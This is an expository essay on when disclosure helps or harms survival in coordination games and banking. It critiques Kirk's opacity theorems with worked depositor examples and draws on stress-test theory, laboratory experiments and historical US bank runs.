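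### Scouting before a joint hunt

Letting players read each other's strategies usually adds equilibria. Kuhle (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, shows that letting them observe plans they can still change may instead remove some. Two hunters each prepare to hunt stag or hare. Suppose each earns 8 if both hunt stag and 4 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the one who hunts hare earns 6 and the other earns 1. Without scouting each other's plans, hunting stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter does so at least 60 per cent of the time.

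In Kuhle's model, each hunter sees the other's equipment, with some error, before the hunt. Either can then call off the hunt, and both prepare again after a delay that reduces their payoffs. Suppose both normally hunt hare, but one prepares for stag by mistake 1 per cent of the time. The other can prepare for stag every time and go ahead only when she sees stag equipment. The table shows her average payoff when she goes ahead, before subtracting the loss from delay. Hunting hare would earn her 4.02.

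| Accuracy of scouting | Share of stag sightings that are correct | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 16% | 2.1 |
| 99% | 50% | 4.5 |
| 99.9% | 91% | 7.4 |

At 99 per cent accuracy, she waits about 50 rounds on average, so she gains only if each delay reduces her payoff by less than about a quarter of 1 per cent. Kuhle proves that if both players occasionally prepare for stag by mistake, they almost always end up hunting stag together in every equilibrium, provided that scouting is accurate enough and each delay reduces payoffs by little enough. The rarer the mistakes, the more accurate scouting must be.

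The result depends on each hunter being able to call off the hunt. If either can force the hunt to go ahead without penalty, a hunter who prepares for stag can no longer wait for a willing partner. Both hunting hare is then an equilibrium again if mistakes are rare enough, however accurate the scouting is.

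## Limiting information where failure is irreversible

Kuhle's hunters can call off a hunt and prepare again, but a failed bank usually stays closed. Kirk argues that when people may react to bad news in ways that cause a permanent collapse, such as a bankruptcy, sovereign default or revolt, players need some opacity to survive.

### A bank that either depositor can bring down

Suppose two depositors have money in a bank whose loans are either good or bad. A depositor who withdraws gets 0.6. One who stays gets 1 if the loans are good and the other stays too, and 0 otherwise. If either withdraws, the bank fails with probability 0.5 and never reopens. Both depositors believe the loans are good with probability b. If b is below 0.6, each does better to withdraw whatever the other does. If b is 0.6 or more, there is an equilibrium in which both stay, and the calculations below assume they play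 it.

Kirk's model allows any number of players and periods. The state changes over time, partly in response to what the players do. If it enters an *absorbing failure set*, it never leaves, and everyone earns zero from then on. The players cannot see the state. Before play starts, they jointly choose the opacity λ of a public channel. They then see essentially the same signals and hold the same belief about the state.

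The *survival value* V_T(b) is the probability of staying out of the failure set for T periods, starting from belief b and given the players' strategies. For the two depositors and one period, it is 1 if b is at least 0.6, and 0.5 otherwise.

Even the clearest channel contains a little noise, ε, which Kirk lets shrink to zero. He calls strategies *limit-viable* if the probability of failure within any finite number of periods shrinks to zero with ε. He considers certain survival too strict a standard, because a noisy signal can always mislead someone.

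### Why a sudden switch does not make silence best

Kirk calls information *weaponized* if there is a belief at which the players switch from an action that cannot cause failure to one that causes it with at least some fixed probability. His central lemma is that the survival value is then concave near that belief. If this were true, any signal that moved beliefs up or down around that point would lower survival on average, and clearer signals move beliefs more.

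The depositors meet Kirk's condition, but their survival value is not concave near 0.6. At a belief of 0.59, the bank survives half the time. A signal equally likely to move the belief to 0.57 or 0.61 raises the average chance of survival to 0.75.

| Initial belief that loans are good | Survival with no information | Survival with full information | Survival with the best signal |
|---|---|---|---|
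| 0.7 | 1 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

If depositors start with a belief of 0.7 that the loans are good, they stay when they learn nothing. If they learn everything, they withdraw in the 30 per cent of cases where the loans are bad, and half of those banks fail. If they start at 0.5, they withdraw when they learn nothing, so information can only help. The best signal, as concavification would show, raises their belief to exactly 0.6 with probability 5/6 and otherwise reveals that the loans are bad. The bank then survives with probability 5/6 + 1/6 × 1/2, or about 0.92.

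A clearer signal does not always reduce survival, even from a good starting point. Suppose an audit reveals the truth, but a clerk reverses its result with probability r.

| Share of audits reversed | Survival from 0.7 | Survival from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

When the initial belief is 0.7, an equilibrium in which the bank is certain to survive requires the clerk to reverse at least 39 per cent of audits. If he reverses slightly fewer, a bad report pushes the belief below 0.6 and the probability of survival drops to 0.77. Below the 39 per cent threshold, making the audit more accurate helps, because fewer good banks are wrongly condemned. When the initial belief is 0.5, no signal can make survival certain, because posteriors must average 0.5 and some of them must therefore be below 0.6.

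Kirk's definition requires the risk of failure to jump, but in his proof of the lemma he assumes that the risk changes continuously and only its slope jumps. He then treats the survival curve as concave, even though its slope increases at the switching point, which makes it convex there.

The lemma's conclusion can hold if confidence falls gradually. Suppose the bank has many depositors, more of whom withdraw as their belief worsens, and the risk of failure rises steadily from zero at a belief of 0.6 to one half at a belief of zero. With an initial belief of 0.5 and no further information, the bank now survives 92 per cent of the time. Full information lowers this to 75 per cent, and no signal raises survival from any starting belief. Kirk's case for opacity therefore fits a gradual loss of confidence better than the "cliff" he describes.

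Irreversibility also matters less than Kirk suggests. The depositors' survival value has the same shape when there is only one period and no future to lose. Static persuasion problems have a counterpart to this shape, contrary to Kirk's claim, because the prosecutor's payoff jumps in the same way when the judge becomes willing to convict.

### What remains of the three theorems

Kirk's first theorem is that full transparency gives the lowest chance of survival and that enough opacity does at least as well, so any limit-viable equilibrium needs some opacity. The theorem depends on the lemma, and both fail. When the initial belief is 0.5, the depositors' bank survives more often with full transparency than with silence. When it is 0.7, the bank survives more often with a perfect audit than with one that is wrong 30 per cent of the time. It is true, though weaker, that if the players would choose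 the safe action without any news, silence is at least as good for survival as any signal.

Kirk's second theorem is that some games have no limit-viable equilibrium under full transparency but have one under sufficient opacity. This is true, but the game he constructs does not prove it. In that game, two players each continue or withdraw, and a single withdrawal causes failure, which destroys everything and leaves both with zero. If both continue, each gets a positive amount in one state and zero in the other, so continuing is never worse than withdrawing. Both players always continuing is therefore an equilibrium, however clear the signals are, and it never leads to failure. Kirk also calculates that failure becomes certain as the noise vanishes, but the expression he uses tends to 0, not 1.

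The depositors' bank is a valid example when the initial belief is 0.7, because withdrawing pays the depositors something. With full transparency, both depositors withdraw whenever the loans are bad, so the bank fails at least 15 per cent of the time in every equilibrium. If the clerk reverses 40 per cent of audits, there is an equilibrium in which the bank never fails. But his errors must not shrink with ε. In Kirk's game, the noise has variance ελ, so for any fixed λ the signals become exact as ε approaches zero.

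Kirk's third theorem says that players who choose the channel jointly will never choose full transparency if every equilibrium under it fails the limit-viability test and some more opaque channel has an equilibrium that passes. The proof does not use the faulty lemma, but its premises contain most of the conclusion. It also requires players to prefer survival to anything they could gain by risking failure, which Kirk's stated conditions do not guarantee.

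If the depositors learn nothing and always stay, each averages 0.7. If they learn everything, they can stay with a good bank and withdraw from a bad one, so each averages 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. They would therefore choose full transparency and accept that the bank fails 15 per cent of the time.

### Who bears the cost of failure

Limit-viability is a standard that Kirk imposes, and players may not want to meet it because it counts failures and ignores what they earn. Kirk (2025), in *Sustainable Exploitation Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, tries to derive survival from payoffs. One player extracts value from another who cannot leave, as a powerful state might from a dependent one, and too much extraction destroys the relationship. Kirk proves that no equilibrium risks collapse if a safe action is always available, every unsafe action carries at least some minimum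 risk, and collapse brings a large enough penalty. Losing all future income may not be a large enough penalty, since an impatient player may accept that loss for a large gain today. Kirk's model of opacity includes no penalty beyond lost future income.

Adding a cost of failure, M, for each depositor does not create a need for opacity in the bank example. If the loans are bad and the other depositor stays, withdrawing pays 0.6 − 0.5M and staying pays nothing. If M is less than 1.2, each depositor gains by withdrawing from a bad bank, so both want to know when the loans are bad. If M is more than 1.2, there is an equilibrium in which both stay even when they know the loans are bad, so the bank can survive without opacity.

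The case for opacity is stronger when failure hurts people who have no say in it, such as the bank's borrowers. If the two depositors bear no penalty, full information raises their combined payoff by 0.36 but leads to failure 15 per cent of the time. A regulator who cares about everyone would therefore prefer silence if failure harms outsiders by more than 2.4.

The information must also stay hidden. Kirk assumes that nobody can acquire a private signal, which he considers realistic where an accounting standard or a statistical agency controls what people can learn. But if one depositor could secretly find out whether the loans are bad, he would pay up to 0.18 to do so, because they are bad 30 per cent of the time and he then gets 0.6 by withdrawing and nothing by staying. If the information costs less than 0.18, there is no equilibrium in which both depositors remain uninformed and stay.

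The joint choice of the channel raises a similar problem. Kirk does not specify what happens if the players disagree about λ. Yet in proving his third theorem, he has one player switch to a more opaque channel and assumes that everyone then plays the corresponding equilibrium. If one player could do this alone, another could presumably switch back.

Kirk's two applications do not quite match his model either. One is a coordination game in which the players receive separate private signals instead of a public one. In the other, a colonial power chooses how much to extract from a colony and how clearly to observe the colony's stability. The colony does not act, so the colonial power is the only player and a free signal cannot lower its expected payoff. Secrecy might make sense in a model where potential rebels read the same reports.

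### Private noise and public noise

Kirk contrasts his result with global games, such as the earlier one between two investors, in which even a tiny private error selects a single equilibrium. In his game, survival is possible only if the depositors' report is very noisy and both see the same one. The equilibrium in which both withdraw remains even then.

Private noise can have the opposite effect on the same bank. Suppose the probability that the loans are good varies from bank to bank, and each depositor sees it with a small independent error. A depositor on the borderline between staying and withdrawing would think the other about equally likely to do either. Staying would then pay her at most about 0.5, and she can get 0.6 by withdrawing, so no such borderline can exist. Both depositors therefore withdraw from every bank, even one whose loans are almost certainly good. If both could see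 the probability exactly, they could stay whenever it was at least 0.6.

### Stress tests in good times and bad

Regulators face a version of this choice when they decide whether to publish stress test results, which estimate how well each bank would withstand a shock. *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2013) models a bank that can make a profitable investment only if it has at least 1 unit of cash. The bank's asset will pay an amount θ plus a random shock. The regulator knows θ, but buyers know only how common each value is. Before the shock arrives, the bank can sell the asset for its expected value, which insures the bank against a bad shock.

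For example, suppose there are equal numbers of strong, middling and weak banks, and the shock is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Middling banks have a θ of 0.9 and weak banks have a θ of 0.5. Strong banks have a θ of 1.7 in good times and 1.3 in bad times, so the average across all banks is 1.03 in good times and 0.9 in bad times. The table shows how many banks end up able to invest if none of them knows its own θ.

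| | No disclosure | Full disclosure | Best disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good times | 100% | 57% | 100% |
| Bad times | 45% | 57% | 85% |

In good times, if the regulator discloses nothing, every bank can sell its asset for 1.03. Full disclosure leaves the middling and weak banks unable to raise the 1 they need to invest, which is the loss of insurance that Hirshleifer described. In bad times, without disclosure an asset would sell for only 0.9, so every bank keeps its asset and hopes for a good shock. The regulator then does best to give a high score to all the strong and middling banks and to 40 per cent of the weak ones. The average θ in this group is 1, so each bank in it can sell its asset for just enough to invest.

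Goldstein and Leitner prove that this pattern is general. If banks do not know their own θ, disclosing nothing is optimal when the average is at or above the critical level, and only partial disclosure is optimal when the average is below it. The depositors' bank followed the same rule, with the initial belief in place of the average.

Goldstein and Leitner find that the regulator should generally disclose more if each bank knows its own θ, sometimes even when the average bank is healthy. Suppose the investment earns a profit of 1. In good times, a strong bank has an 85 per cent chance of reaching 1 without selling, so it will not sell for less than 1.55. If the regulator discloses nothing, the strong banks refuse to sell at the average price, the price falls for everyone else, and no bank sells. Only 52 per cent can then invest. Full disclosure raises this to 57 per cent, and the best partial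 disclosure raises it to 61 per cent.

Both versions assume that the regulator can commit to a disclosure rule. Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta (2015), in *Transparency in the Financial System*, study banks whose lenders may refuse to renew their loans. They also find that disclosing information about individual banks stabilises the system in a crisis and destabilises it in normal times. But if everyone expects the regulator to disclose more in a crisis, disclosure itself reveals that times are bad, so the regulator is tempted to stay silent and may disclose too little.

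In Parlatore Siritto's model in *Transparency and Bank runs*, depositors who do not need their money yet have no reason to withdraw it early when their signals are too vague to distinguish good states from bad. More precise signals can make runs more likely and leave people worse off.

### Depositors in the laboratory

Chakravarty, Choo and colleagues (2021), in *Should regulators always be transparent?*, tested disclosure on 304 students in Germany. In each round, two students had 400 points each in a bank and decided whether to withdraw early or late. A single early withdrawal destroyed the bank and left 400 points for whoever had withdrawn early. If both waited, each received the bank's long-term return. This return was equally likely to be any multiple of 50 from 0 to 500 when the outlook was weak, and ranged from 300 to 800 when it was strong. Some students learned the return before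 deciding, and others knew only the outlook.

The table shows how often students withdrew early. The "worse" banks are those where disclosure significantly increased early withdrawals, and the "better" banks are those where it reduced them. The last column weights each group by how common it was.

| Outlook | No disclosure | Disclosure, worse banks | Disclosure, other banks | Disclosure, better banks | Disclosure, all banks |
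|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 95% | 97% | 86% | 38% | 78% |
| Strong | 30% | 77% | 31% | 14% | 34% |

The direction of both effects matches the theory. When the outlook was weak, almost everyone withdrew if nothing was disclosed, so disclosure could do little further harm to bad banks and saved some good ones. When the outlook was strong, disclosure exposed the few bad banks.

Disclosure lowered early withdrawals by about 17 percentage points in the weak outlook and raised them by about 4 in the strong one. The difference between these effects would have been smaller if students had always played the best available equilibrium. Disclosure would then have lowered early withdrawals from 100 to 73 per cent in the weak outlook and raised them from 0 to 18 per cent in the strong one. But in practice many students with a strong outlook withdrew early even without bad news, and learning that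 their bank was good reassured some of them.

A return of 450 was good news to students who had expected less and bad news to those who had expected more. The first group thought there was a 28 per cent chance that their partner would withdraw early, and the second group put the chance at 42 per cent. The two groups' own withdrawals did not differ significantly. Depositors may therefore worry more about how others will react to bad news than about the news itself.

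### What happens to real banks

Outside the laboratory, uninsured depositors do respond more strongly to clearer information. In *Bank Transparency and Deposit Flows*, Chen, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) studied US commercial banks from 1994 to 2019 and measured each bank's transparency by how well its published accounts predicted its later loan losses. When a bank was one standard deviation more transparent, its uninsured deposits were 26 per cent more sensitive to its performance.

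Insured deposits partly made up for this. When transparent banks performed badly, they raised their interest rates and attracted insured money, so their total deposits were not significantly more sensitive to performance than those of other banks. This increased their funding costs and lowered their profits. The study covers ordinary movements of deposits and very few runs, so it supports the claim that precise news moves depositors, but doesn't show that it makes banks fail.

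Bank runs also end in failure less often than Kirk's argument suggests. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used language models to process historical newspapers and identified 3,984 runs on individual US banks between 1863 and 1934. Among nationally chartered banks, a run raised the probability of failure that year by 38 percentage points, from less than 1 per cent, but more banks survived a run than failed.

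A run raised the probability of failure by 59 percentage points for the weakest tenth of banks, judged by their published accounts, but by only about 10 points for the strongest tenth. Correia and colleagues also found 53 runs that started from a false rumour or a misunderstanding. Only 11 per cent of those ended in failure, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent.

In the depositors' example, withdrawals destroyed good and bad banks equally often. Suppose instead that they destroy 10 per cent of good banks and 59 per cent of bad ones. From an initial belief of 0.5, full information now raises survival only from 0.66 to 0.71, because most of the banks it rescues would have survived anyway. From 0.7, it lowers survival from 1 to 0.82, and all the banks that fail have bad loans. This use of the figures is rough, because published accounts are an imperfect guide to the quality of a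 bank's loans. But it suggests that the danger and the benefit of disclosure depend on whether runs destroy good banks, which they rarely do in these data.

Banks often survived because someone produced more information during the run. In about 28 per cent of the runs that did not end in failure, the bank temporarily stopped paying out deposits. According to *Bank Failures* (2026), a review of the historical evidence, these pauses allowed examiners and local associations of banks to audit a troubled bank and confirm that it was solvent. Some banks also had truckloads of cash delivered where depositors could see them. These measures make sense when depositors already fear the worst, as in the example that starts from 0.5.

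The largest such case was in March 1933, after customers had withdrawn more than a fifth of all US deposits within a few months. President Roosevelt closed every bank and promised that only sound ones would reopen. According to NBER's *Lessons from the Federal Bank Holiday of 1933* (2023), 11,793 of 16,790 commercial banks had fully reopened by the end of the month, and nearly 4,000 never did. Deposits returned at once, but the government also supported the reopened banks, so the return can't be credited to the information alone.

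The order of reopening also became a signal. Roosevelt had told the public not to read anything into it, but banks that reopened in March had 15 per cent more assets by July, relative to their size before the closure, than those that reopened between April and June. In their hurry, officials sometimes cleared weaker banks first. *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* (Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, 2023) found that deposits grew faster at banks that reopened quickly than at comparable or stronger banks that reopened days or weeks later. The later banks' disadvantage lasted for a decade, but the shift of money between banks had no measurable effect on how fast local economies recovered.

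Disclosure did more direct harm when it exposed banks that had asked for help. During the Depression, some of the banks that had secretly borrowed from the government's emergency lender were unexpectedly named in published lists. *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017) finds that depositors withdrew more from these banks than from those left off the lists, though the effect wore off for banks on earlier lists once later ones appeared. In the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve published stress test results but not the names of the banks that used its special lending facilities.
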